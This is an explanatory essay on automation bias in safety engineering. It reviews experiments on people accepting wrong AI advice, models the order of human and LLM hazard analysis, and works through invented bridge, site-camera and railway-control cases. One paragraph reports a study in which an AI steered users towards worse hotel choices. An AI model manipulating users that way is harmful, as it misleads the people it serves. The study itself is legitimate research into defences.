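*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, in which 80 students did a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges never did.

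| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 47% | 99% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

Students without the aid responded to 97% of the six events the aid did not announce, and students with it responded to 59%. (Skitka's text gives 65%, but students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, which is a 59% response rate, and only that figure fits the totals.) Students with the aid also followed about four of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

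Over the whole session in the 1999 paper, the aid helped. Students who had it gave about six fewer correct responses on the 12 events it missed, but about 11 more on the others. The abstract reports only that the students without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 missed events. The aid would have done net harm if a mistake on those events had mattered roughly twice as much as a mistake on the others. That is quite possible in safety work, where the unusual event is often the dangerous one.

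On average, the students thought the aid was about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%, but they still made mistakes by relying on it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, although this person also had multiplication problems to do. Telling students they must verify each instruction did not help, nor did adding "Verify" to the on-screen instructions. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not reduce errors of omission. The students had only a few minutes' practice and no lives were at stake, so the figures do not carry over to a control room. The results are still a reason not to assume that a second signature or a printed reminder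 will prevent such errors.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues report the best-known experiment with an LLM, which involved 758 management consultants. Some used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and the others worked without AI. On ordinary consulting tasks, the consultants with AI worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also set a business problem chosen to be beyond the AI's ability. The problem's spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but the interview notes showed that it was wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the problem right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

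GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so this particular problem is little evidence of what AI can do today. The study still matters because the consultants had no reliable way to tell which kind of task they were facing. Harvard Business School lists the risk of "overtrusting polished outputs" among the paper's themes. The experiment did not compare different orders of working, so *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, overstates the result when it treats the 19-point fall as direct evidence that the way people and AI share a job determines whether the AI helps.

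### Newer evidence on trained staff

Students and paid volunteers may care less about the task than professionals do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this suspicion. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

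Military training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the general public. People with long practice at one narrow judgement also seem fairly unlikely to accept wrong advice. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* studied 24 people who each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close together. Advice that was right 90% of the time made them more accurate, with little misuse.

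Expertise does not fully protect staff from accepting wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI rating, although reading such images is their job.

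The same paper cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. Some of what people call automation bias is therefore probably deference to advice from any source. An engineer might also accept a wrong hazard list from an experienced colleague, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

Evidence on infrastructure staff is thinner. *The Competence Shadow* argues that engineers who review an AI's hazard analysis mostly check the hazards it found, because that work has a clear end and shows progress, while searching for missing hazards is open-ended. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of their effort, but nobody measured this. Siddique also expects engineers to doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that the AI did not list. Both ideas are consistent with the errors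 of omission in the flight experiment, but neither has been tested on practising engineers.

Surveys of operators do not show where staff are likely to accept wrong AI advice. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students about a simulated collision-avoidance assistant. Respondents worried that officers, especially junior ones, would come to depend on it, yet they were unlikely to change their decisions after seeing its advice. However, the assistant never gave wrong advice, and most respondents had already chosen the right action, so they had little reason to change. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) tested an LLM assistant on industrial tasks but recorded how willing people said they were to rely on it, not whether they accepted its mistakes.

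Most of the evidence that staff may accept wrong AI advice when working with safety documents, site cameras and railway control comes from medical and laboratory studies. These studies show that trained people can accept wrong advice even with better evidence in front of them, but they can't be used to predict how often engineers on a particular site will do so.

### Conditions that raise over-reliance

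Staff are most likely to accept wrong AI advice when they have no independent information to check it against, but supplying that information is not enough by itself. The flight students overlooked accurate gauges on their own screens while they were also steering and watching a map. Parasuraman and Manzey emphasise competition between tasks more than any other condition.

Time pressure has an uncertain effect on how much people rely on AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, notes that some experiments found more dependence on automation under time limits and others found less. People in a hurry may ignore the advice and decide for themselves. Advice can also add to the work. Bainbridge described a study, not about time pressure, in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check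 the computer as well. On a site, a short deadline more predictably leaves staff without time for outside checks, such as phoning the gas company.

An LLM's fluency also removes a clue that people get from colleagues. A ground engineer asked about railway signalling will usually hesitate or suggest calling somebody else, but an LLM may write about signalling and ground engineering with equal assurance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that an LLM gives advice on many subjects in one consistent voice, and that readers without a checking procedure for the subject have limited means of judging the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood the material well when they had learned the least.

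Several studies also link harder tasks and more elaborate explanations to greater over-reliance, according to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Engineers are therefore more likely to accept wrong advice if the software lets them accept a draft with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it.

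### Why better AI can make each error harder to catch

High accuracy is one of the conditions that make staff likely to accept wrong AI advice, even though project teams want accurate tools. Suppose an engineer reviews five AI drafts a week. If one draft in ten contains a serious error, the engineer meets one about every two weeks and stays alert. At one in fifty the gap is ten weeks, and at one in a thousand it is nearly four years. By then the engineer has had very little practice at finding errors and is used to finding none.

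It is partly sensible for staff to read a tool's output less closely as the tool improves, because each check is less likely to find anything. They become complacent when they cut checking further than the error rate justifies. Safety depends on how many errors get through, which is the number of outputs multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 drafts a year.

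| Tool | Drafts with an error | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that reach the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 10% of drafts | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Wrong in 4% of drafts | 40 | 20% | 32 |
| Wrong in 2% of drafts | 20 | 10% | 18 |

The second tool is much more accurate than the first, but the site is slightly less safe. The error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, while the share of errors that reviewers missed rose from 30% to 80%, a factor of about 2.7. With the third tool, reviewers are even less likely to catch each error, but the total number reaching the site falls by 40%. Once the tool is wrong in fewer than 3% of drafts, fewer errors reach the site than before, even if reviewers catch none of them.

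That comparison assumes that the workload and the seriousness of the errors stay the same, but either could change. If easier drafting leads the contractor to produce 3,000 documents a year, the third tool lets through 54 errors. A new version may also remove many trivial mistakes but leave the rare, dangerous ones, as when an LLM stops misspelling street names but still skips handwritten notes on old drawings. According to a NASA presentation on automation failures, a higher degree of automation increases both the benefits when it works and the problems when it fails.

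Most experiments test tools far worse than a company would buy, because researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. The catch rates in the table are therefore not reliable forecasts. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment in emergency medicine, made its simulated AI wrong a quarter of the time so that there were enough errors to measure over-reliance but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. The decline in vigilance at one error in a thousand is therefore an extrapolation, though vigilance research makes it a reasonable one.

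### When staff reject good advice

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Such under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance but may be just as common. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets and the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison depends partly on how often the advice was right, since more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it.

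One experiment replayed air traffic controllers' own earlier decisions to them as advice from a computer, and they rejected 25% of it. They may have distrusted the computer, or they may not always solve the same conflict in the same way. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), a follow-up to the experiment, examined the second possibility. If controllers are inconsistent, some of the rejections had nothing to do with the advice coming from a computer.

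*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common cause of under-reliance. Even an accurate system can produce many of them. In an invented example, vehicles make 2,000 movements a week in a compound, and somebody steps into a vehicle's path during four of them. The camera system catches all four, but it also sounds falsely on 1% of the other movements, which adds about 20 alarms. The supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, while drivers learn that only about one alarm in six is for a person in the vehicle's path.

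People can also lose more trust in a machine than in a colleague after a visible mistake. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. This matters for LLMs because some of their mistakes are easier to see than others. Staff will notice if a draft warns about a canal that isn't there, but not if it leaves out a power cable. The engineer may then start ignoring the tool's suggestions, which are often useful, while still assuming that its lists are complete.

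A project that watches only for over-reliance can easily lead staff to reject more correct advice. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) advises testers to measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Acceptance rates give a rough first check if the tool's accuracy is known. If advice is right 90% of the time and controllers accept 98% of it, they are accepting at least eight wrong recommendations in every hundred. If they accept only 60%, they are rejecting at least 30 good ones. Even if they accept exactly 90%, the accepted recommendations could include all the wrong ones.

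### A short method, applied to the bridge

Once a team has decided what each AI tool may do, it can look for the points where staff are likely to accept wrong advice. This takes an afternoon or two and can be done before anything goes wrong.

1. Follow one job from start to finish with the people who do it. Mark every point where somebody acts on an AI output, or takes its silence as good news.
2. At each point, write down what that person would see if the output were wrong or missing. Circle the point if it would look the same as on a good day.
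3. Note what else the person is doing at that moment, how long they have, when anyone last caught the tool making a mistake, and how much work it takes to disagree.
4. Ask what harm would follow from ignoring a correct output there, and whether staff have recently seen anything that would teach them to ignore it.

The team should look first at the circled points where a mistake could kill someone, then at places where people have good reason to be frustrated with the tool.

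On the invented bridge project, the team follows a real hazard list and finds that the safety engineer has begun to write shorter ones, expecting the LLM's search of old jobs to fill the gaps. This step had looked fairly safe because the LLM may add hazards but not remove them. The team circles it because a hazard that both the engineer and the LLM miss won't appear on the list. The engineer should finish a full list before running the search. The team also finds that the search returns about forty suggestions per job, mostly about noise and dust, and that the engineer skims them, although one of last month's, about an old signalling cable, was correct.

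Most of the trouble in the compound is at one corner, where the crew moves the barriers for deliveries and the marshal is often busy with the delivery driver's paperwork. A loose tarpaulin keeps setting off the camera alarm there, so drivers have stopped reacting to it. The supervisor, however, assumes the corner is clear when the alarm is quiet. Drivers therefore rely on the alarm too little, while the supervisor relies on it too much. The contractor ties down the tarpaulin, gives the paperwork to someone else and stops vehicles whenever the barriers are open.

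The most serious finding is in the control room. The railway has set the software not to recommend reopening the line until the controller logs a call from the person in charge of the track work. At about 4:40 a.m., near the end of a weekend closure, two crews are working under separate people in charge, and the controller is also dealing with a signal failure elsewhere. The first crew calls to say it is clear of the track. When the controller logs the call, the software recommends reopening the line, although the second crew is still on the track and the screen looks the same as it would if both crews had left.

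The block checked only that somebody had logged a call, but everyone had come to treat it as proof that the track was empty. The railway changes the block to require a separate entry for each crew and has a second controller handle the signal failure until the line is open. The team then asks where controllers might reject correct advice, and learns that a faulty sensor has caused the software to recommend two unnecessary closures that week. Controllers admit they would probably hesitate over a third. Until an engineer replaces the sensor, the railway tells them to treat every closure recommendation as a report of danger and stop the trains.

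## Ordering the work so that engineers think before they see the AI's answer

On the invented bridge project, the safety engineer now has to finish a full hazard list before anyone uses the LLM to search old jobs. This takes extra time on every job. Whether it is worth the time depends on how many hazards an LLM finds by itself, and on how much worse engineers get at finding hazards once they have seen its list.

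### How a hazard and operability study works

Much of the research concerns the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines as a structured examination of a process or operation to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or make the process run badly. A team of people who design, run and maintain the system usually carries out the study in a series of meetings.

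1. The team divides the process or operation into small parts, called nodes, and states what each one is supposed to do.
2. It applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse", "early" and "late" to each node. Every combination that makes sense is a deviation.
3. For each deviation, it works out the causes, the consequences and the safeguards already in place.
4. It rates the risk and assigns an action to somebody wherever the safeguards fall short.

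In the invented project, one node is the lift of a new beam over the track. Applying the guide word "late" to this node yields a lift that is still under way when the line is due to reopen. High wind could cause this delay, and the team might respond by setting a latest start time for each lift.

The guide words turn the study into a long series of short questions, which suits an LLM. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) shows how complete the result can look. AI agents wrote an ammonia plant HAZOP with 16 nodes, 67 deviations, 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 actions. The project marks every entry as "proposed" and records that no HAZOP team has met. A team that met now would see the whole study before its members had thought about the plant themselves.

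Other tests use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a set of controllers and looks for unsafe control actions, such as closing a valve too late.

### What LLMs find and what they get wrong

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3. The researchers described a water heater to it and asked 78 questions about whether a particular control action could cause a dangerous event. Fifty of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 46 contained something wrong. As the researchers made the heater more complicated, the share of words in wrong statements rose from 11% to 36%. In one answer, ChatGPT stated that the inflow valve did not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although cold water coming in lowers that temperature.

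In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini each write whole HAZOP worksheets unaided from the same piping diagram. The worksheets closely resembled one prepared by experts, scoring above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. They also relied heavily on safeguards that depend on people following instructions.

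Results for STPA are similar. Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced needed expert correction. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that both ChatGPT and Gemini produced alone.

GPT-3 and the GPT-4 models are now well out of date. A current model should not make the inflow valve mistake, and would probably produce a higher share of valid HAZOP scenarios, but we would need to rerun the same test to know how much higher.

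A newer and much larger test suggests that AI models still struggle to explain how a hazard would arise. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses by certified car-safety engineers, all about cars that produce driving force when they should not. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When given a few worked examples, the models nearly always named the right people at risk. But their explanations of how the danger would arise in the particular situation scored at most 0.20 out of 1, often because they left out important details. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as plausible, but by this measure most were incorrect.

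Rating the risk was harder still. At best, a model put 53% of cases in the correct risk class, and no model scored above 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes equal weight. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous mistake more common. They wrongly classed 41% of the cases that needed special safety measures as needing none, up from 15%.

An LLM's suggestions are therefore worth having, but its risk ratings are not a safe starting point for an engineer. These tests mostly score what the LLM wrote, so they give little information about the share of a real site's hazards that it would miss. The best order of work depends heavily on that share.

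### The competence shadow

Siddique's 2026 paper models the choice mathematically. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after they see an AI's analysis. The model has four mechanisms, each with a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means no harm.

- Framing: the AI's list sets the categories, and engineers find it harder to think of hazards that do not fit them. If an LLM sorts the bridge hazards by machine, a misunderstanding between two crews has no obvious place. The factor is 0.8.
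- Attention: checking the AI's list leaves only 0.3 of the effort for finding other hazards.
- Confidence: self-doubt leads engineers to drop some of the hazards that the AI did not list, and they keep 0.7 of them.
- Time pressure: managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24, a factor of 0.6.

Multiplying all four gives about 0.10, so a reviewer who sees the AI's list first keeps only about a tenth of their normal ability to find hazards missing from it.

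Siddique then compares four ways of sharing the work. In the formulas below, H is the share of hazards one engineer finds alone, A is the share the AI finds, and k is the number of engineers. S is the product of the framing, attention and confidence factors, and T is the time factor.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Engineers review the AI's analysis | A + (1 − A) × [1 − (1 − S × T × H)^k] |
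| Independent | Engineers and AI work separately, then a lead engineer merges the lists | 1 − R × B − (1 − R) × (1 − H)^k × (1 − A) |
| Clerical AI | Engineers find the hazards, and the AI formats and cross-references | H × (1 − E × D) |
| Human first | An engineer finishes a list, then asks the AI what is missing | H + (1 − H) × P × (1 − V) × A |

R is how closely the engineer's misses are linked to the AI's, and B is the chance of a shared blind spot. E is the chance that real safety reasoning gets into the clerical work, and D is the share of hazards affected when it does. P is the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts. V is how far the engineer's list narrows the AI's search, which Siddique calls reverse anchoring.

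With an engineer who finds 85% of hazards and an AI that finds 65%, Siddique gets 68% for AI first, 84% for clerical AI, 88% for independent work and 90% for human first.

### One hundred hazards on the bridge

Suppose the invented bridge job has 100 hazards. Working separately, the safety engineer finds 70 and the LLM finds 50. If their misses are unrelated, the LLM finds half of the 30 hazards that the engineer misses, so merging the two lists gives 85.

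If the engineer reviews the LLM's list instead, the 50 hazards on it stay. Working alone, the engineer would have found 35 of the other 50, but the four factors cut this to about 3.5. The final list has about 53.5 hazards, roughly 16.5 fewer than the engineer would have found without AI.

In the human-first arrangement, the engineer starts with 70. The LLM could add 15, but Siddique assumes that reverse anchoring removes 30% of these and that the engineer rejects 30% of the rest. That leaves about seven, for a total of 77.

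The engineer and the LLM will probably share some blind spots, because both use the same drawings and neither will find a cable that no drawing shows. With Siddique's values of 0.3 for R and 0.4 for B, 22.5 hazards are missed by both instead of 15, and the merged list falls to 77.5. The AI-first formula has no term for shared blind spots, but the same overlap can be applied to it. Working alone, the engineer would have found only 27.5 of the 50 hazards the LLM misses. After seeing the LLM's list first, the engineer still finds a tenth of those 27.5, which brings the total found to 52.8. The last column below shows the worst case, where the LLM misses everything that the engineer misses.

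| Arrangement | Unrelated misses | Partly shared misses | LLM misses all that the engineer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| AI first | 53.5 | 52.8 | 52 |
| Clerical AI | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Human first | 77.4 | 73.7 | 70 |
| Independent | 85 | 77.5 | 70 |

The AI-first results barely change across the table because that order gains so little from the engineer. Independent work loses the most from overlap, since its whole benefit comes from each side finding what the other missed. The contractor can reduce the overlap by giving the LLM material the engineer has not read, such as thousands of old accident reports.

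### How far to trust these numbers

Siddique assumed the values of the factors and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The table therefore illustrates the argument but does not predict what would happen on a real bridge.

Some of the conclusions hold under quite different assumptions. For AI first to match the engineer working alone in the bridge example, the reviewer would have to keep 57% of their ability to find what the LLM missed. The figure in the model is 10%, so seeing the LLM's answer first could impair the reviewer much less than Siddique thinks, and AI first would still do worse than the engineer alone.

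The result is more sensitive to the quality of the AI. If the LLM found 68 of the 100 hazards, AI first would match the engineer alone, and if it found just over 80, AI first would overtake human first. Merging independent lists would still catch at least as many hazards as either list alone, provided nobody discards a real one.

The paper also contains some mistakes. In its main example, it states that showing engineers the AI's answer first does harm unless the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but its own formula puts that threshold at 84%. Its 88% for independent work assumes three engineers, while its 68% for seeing the AI's answer first assumes one. By the same formula, those three engineers would find 88% of hazards without the AI. With one engineer and the AI, the formula gives 84%, slightly less than the 85% the engineer finds alone. That is impossible if the merged list includes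 everything the engineer found, so the assumed blind spots are inconsistent with the other numbers.

Siddique says that time pressure also affects human-first work but leaves it out of the human-first formula, so the table understates its effect. If a manager cut the bridge engineer's hours by the same 40%, human first would fall from 77 hazards to 56, hardly better than AI first. This calculation probably overstates the loss, because it reduces the hazards found in proportion to time, while people usually find the obvious ones early. Still, having the engineer work first may help very little if the manager also cuts the hours.

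The formulas also leave out false hazards. If 37% of an LLM's suggestions were valid, the highest share Lee and colleagues found, a list with 50 real hazards would also contain about 85 invalid suggestions. Someone would have to sort through them, and the bridge engineer was already skimming the LLM's suggestions.

### Experiments on deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think for themselves before they accept an output, for example by having them record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button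 to see it.

| When the AI was wrong | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | not applicable |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people without AI still did much better on these questions. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that writing down an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

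Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice. This matters for hazard lists because an engineer who rejects a correct suggestion misses a hazard.

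Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They were also slightly less keen to use them, though that difference could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on the harder measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement.

Trained staff showed a similar but smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings immediately and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its findings immediately reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On the findings where experts usually agree, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was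 wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Both groups took just over three minutes per X-ray on average.

The radiologists who decided first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, although it was more accurate than they were. They also rated it less useful. A project that makes engineers commit to an answer before they see the AI's can therefore end up paying for advice they rarely take.

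The best evidence against having people answer before they consult the AI comes from a trial with doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85%, those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, and unaided answers scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine points higher, a statistically significant difference.

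The AI in that trial averaged 87% alone, well above the doctors. For an AI that strong, Siddique's formulas also give the AI-first order a slight lead, 88% to 86%, although a diagnosis score is not the same as a share of hazards found. The doctors also had no information beyond the written cases. An engineer who walks around a building site and talks to people learns things that no document records, and the LLM cannot include those in its list.

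Two other experiments found no benefit from adding steps that force people to think. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people chatted with an AI that steered them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. A warning they could dismiss cut the share of these choices they accepted from 72% to 54%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the share was 63%, not clearly different from the 72% with no warning.

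*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist on doctors and medical students, with no AI involved. Those who used it got an average of 2.8 out of 10 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. Doctors interviewed separately liked the checklist and felt that it helped. About three-quarters of the volunteers dropped out, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but the researchers also wondered whether people had clicked through the steps without thinking. The lack of improvement in scores and the doctors' feeling that the checklist helped are both reasons to have engineers complete a piece of work, such as a hazard list, before they see the AI's answer, rather than fill in an extra box on a screen.

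Deciding first seems to add little time on short tasks. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI took 688 seconds per case, against 631 for those who consulted it first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Both groups had to study the case, but an engineer who reviews a finished hazard list can skip much of that work, so having engineers work first on a site is likely to add hours rather than seconds.

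### Keeping the engineer's list away from the AI

Reverse anchoring is the part of Siddique's model with the most direct evidence. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

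Newer models are less easily swayed. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases. When shown a doctor's list that left out the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o included that diagnosis 30 percentage points less often. The average fall was about five points, and Gemini 3 Pro showed no loss at its highest reasoning setting. A good list helped every model, by 20 points on average, but partly because the models copied the answer from it.

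Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which removed many harmful ones. This filter would be a poor way to look for hazards, because a suggestion that appears only once may identify the hazard that everybody else has missed.

A simpler remedy is to withhold the engineer's list from the LLM. Someone runs the LLM in a fresh session with the drawings and records, and the engineer sees its output only after finishing their own list. This makes the two analyses independent and takes only a few minutes of computing. In the bridge example, it raises the total from 77 hazards to 80.5, or to 85 if the engineer also accepts every real hazard the LLM adds.

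The invented contractor adopts this procedure for new types of work.

1. The safety engineer walks the site, phones the gas company and the railway, and writes a full list. The software saves a copy that nobody can edit.
2. A colleague runs the LLM without that list and records the model version and the documents it used. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, give a reason for this record. They applied STPA to AI hazard-analysis tools themselves, and the hazards they found included unlogged LLM calls and documents from different model versions that nobody had told apart.
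3. The engineer compares the lists and decides on each hazard that only the LLM found, with a short reason for any rejection. One button marked "no changes" would invite the engineer to ignore the AI, as the radiologists mostly did.
4. Hazards that only the engineer found stay on the list. Nobody has to defend them because the LLM left them out.
5. The engineer takes the merged list to the crew leaders and asks what is still missing, since neither list may include a hazard that only the crew knows about.

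In a HAZOP meeting, the chair can ask everyone to write down deviations and causes for a node before showing them the AI's entries.

### Which tasks are worth the extra time

Requiring engineers to do the whole analysis themselves appears to give up the hours that contractors buy LLMs to save. That is a fair objection for some tasks, but for others the time saved doesn't justify the hazards missed. In the worked example, putting the AI first and cutting the analysis from 40 hours to 24 saves 16 hours, but the final list has 24 fewer hazards than human-first work would give, based on the model's assumed numbers.

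The saving may also be smaller than it looks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), 1,237 people expected AI to make simple mental tasks faster, but using it made no difference to how long the tasks took. The tasks felt easier, which may be why people overestimate the saving. An LLM probably does speed up drafting a long document, which is a different kind of task, but a contractor should still time the whole job, including the sorting and checking.

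Thinking before seeing the AI's answer is most worthwhile when an omission could kill someone, nothing on the page would reveal it, and the engineer knows things that are not in the records. The fictional contractor sorts its tasks by these three conditions.

| Task | Order of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list for the first night lift | Engineer and LLM separately, then merge | A missing hazard could kill someone and would leave no trace |
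| Same lift a week later, with the same crane | Engineer notes what has changed, then the LLM compares the documents | The full analysis already exists |
| Rating the risks | Engineer rates them without the LLM | Models often put serious risks in too low a class |
| Searching thousands of old accident reports | LLM first | No engineer could read them all, and the site list does not depend on the search |
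| Formatting and cross-referencing | LLM does it | The hazards are already on the list |

Deciding which tasks are clerical takes some care. Putting a hazard list into the client's template is clerical, but merging two entries that look like duplicates may delete a hazard. Siddique assumes that such slips are rare, at 3% for E, and calculates that using AI for clerical work then barely lowers quality. If they rose to 15%, quality in the paper's main example would fall from 84% to about 80%.

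The order should also change if the AI proves better than the staff at finding hazards. The contractor can test this on finished jobs by running the LLM on the original documents and checking whether its list or the engineer's list from the time includes more of the hazards that later came to light. If the LLM clearly finds more, starting with its list becomes reasonable for that type of job, as it was for the doctors. Independent lists would still be safer for the most dangerous work, because the engineer may know about a hazard that the documents leave out.

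Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't work for a railway controller who has only twenty seconds to act. A safety engineer has more time, so the project manager reserves two days for the engineer to write the first hazard list for each new type of lift before seeing the LLM's. The manager includes those two days in the conditions for using the LLM and saves time on formatting and record searches instead.

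## Designing AI advice and warnings for control rooms and construction sites

When controllers and drivers have only seconds to act, they depend on how the advice or warning is designed. Controllers need a different design from drivers because they can often question a recommendation, while drivers can only react to an alarm.

### Four forms of advice

Suppose a signal fails near the hypothetical bridge at 4:40 a.m. and the controller has to decide which trains to hold. The software could recommend a single action, such as holding a freight train at the previous station. It could list several actions and the delay each would cause. It could wait for the controller's plan and point out problems in it, or stay silent until asked for help.

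A single recommendation is the quickest to read. DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail infrastructure, has been piloting this design with its train dispatchers. Two of its staff describe the software in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025). It takes a snapshot of the traffic, spends up to 60 seconds looking for the plan with the least delay, and then recommends changes, such as letting a fast train overtake a slow one.

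In the pilot, dispatchers read each recommendation in a separate window, look for the trains on their main screen and then phone the signaller. Zieger and Richta report that some recommendations go unused because of these steps, especially under stress, when the software should help most. The company plans to show each recommendation on the main screen, next to the conflict it would resolve. If the dispatcher accepts it, the signaller will receive it directly and can accept or reject it, so the two will need to talk only when they disagree. Dispatchers should then use more good advice, but the change also removes a phone call in which one of them might have mentioned information the software lacked.

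TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has a tool called GridOptions that offers operators several ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, with evidence for and against each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, recorded three operators using it. The operators looked at the forecast for the default plan and found the overloaded hours and lines before they opened the table of remedies. The layout gets operators to study the problem before they see the AI's answers, without making them write anything down.

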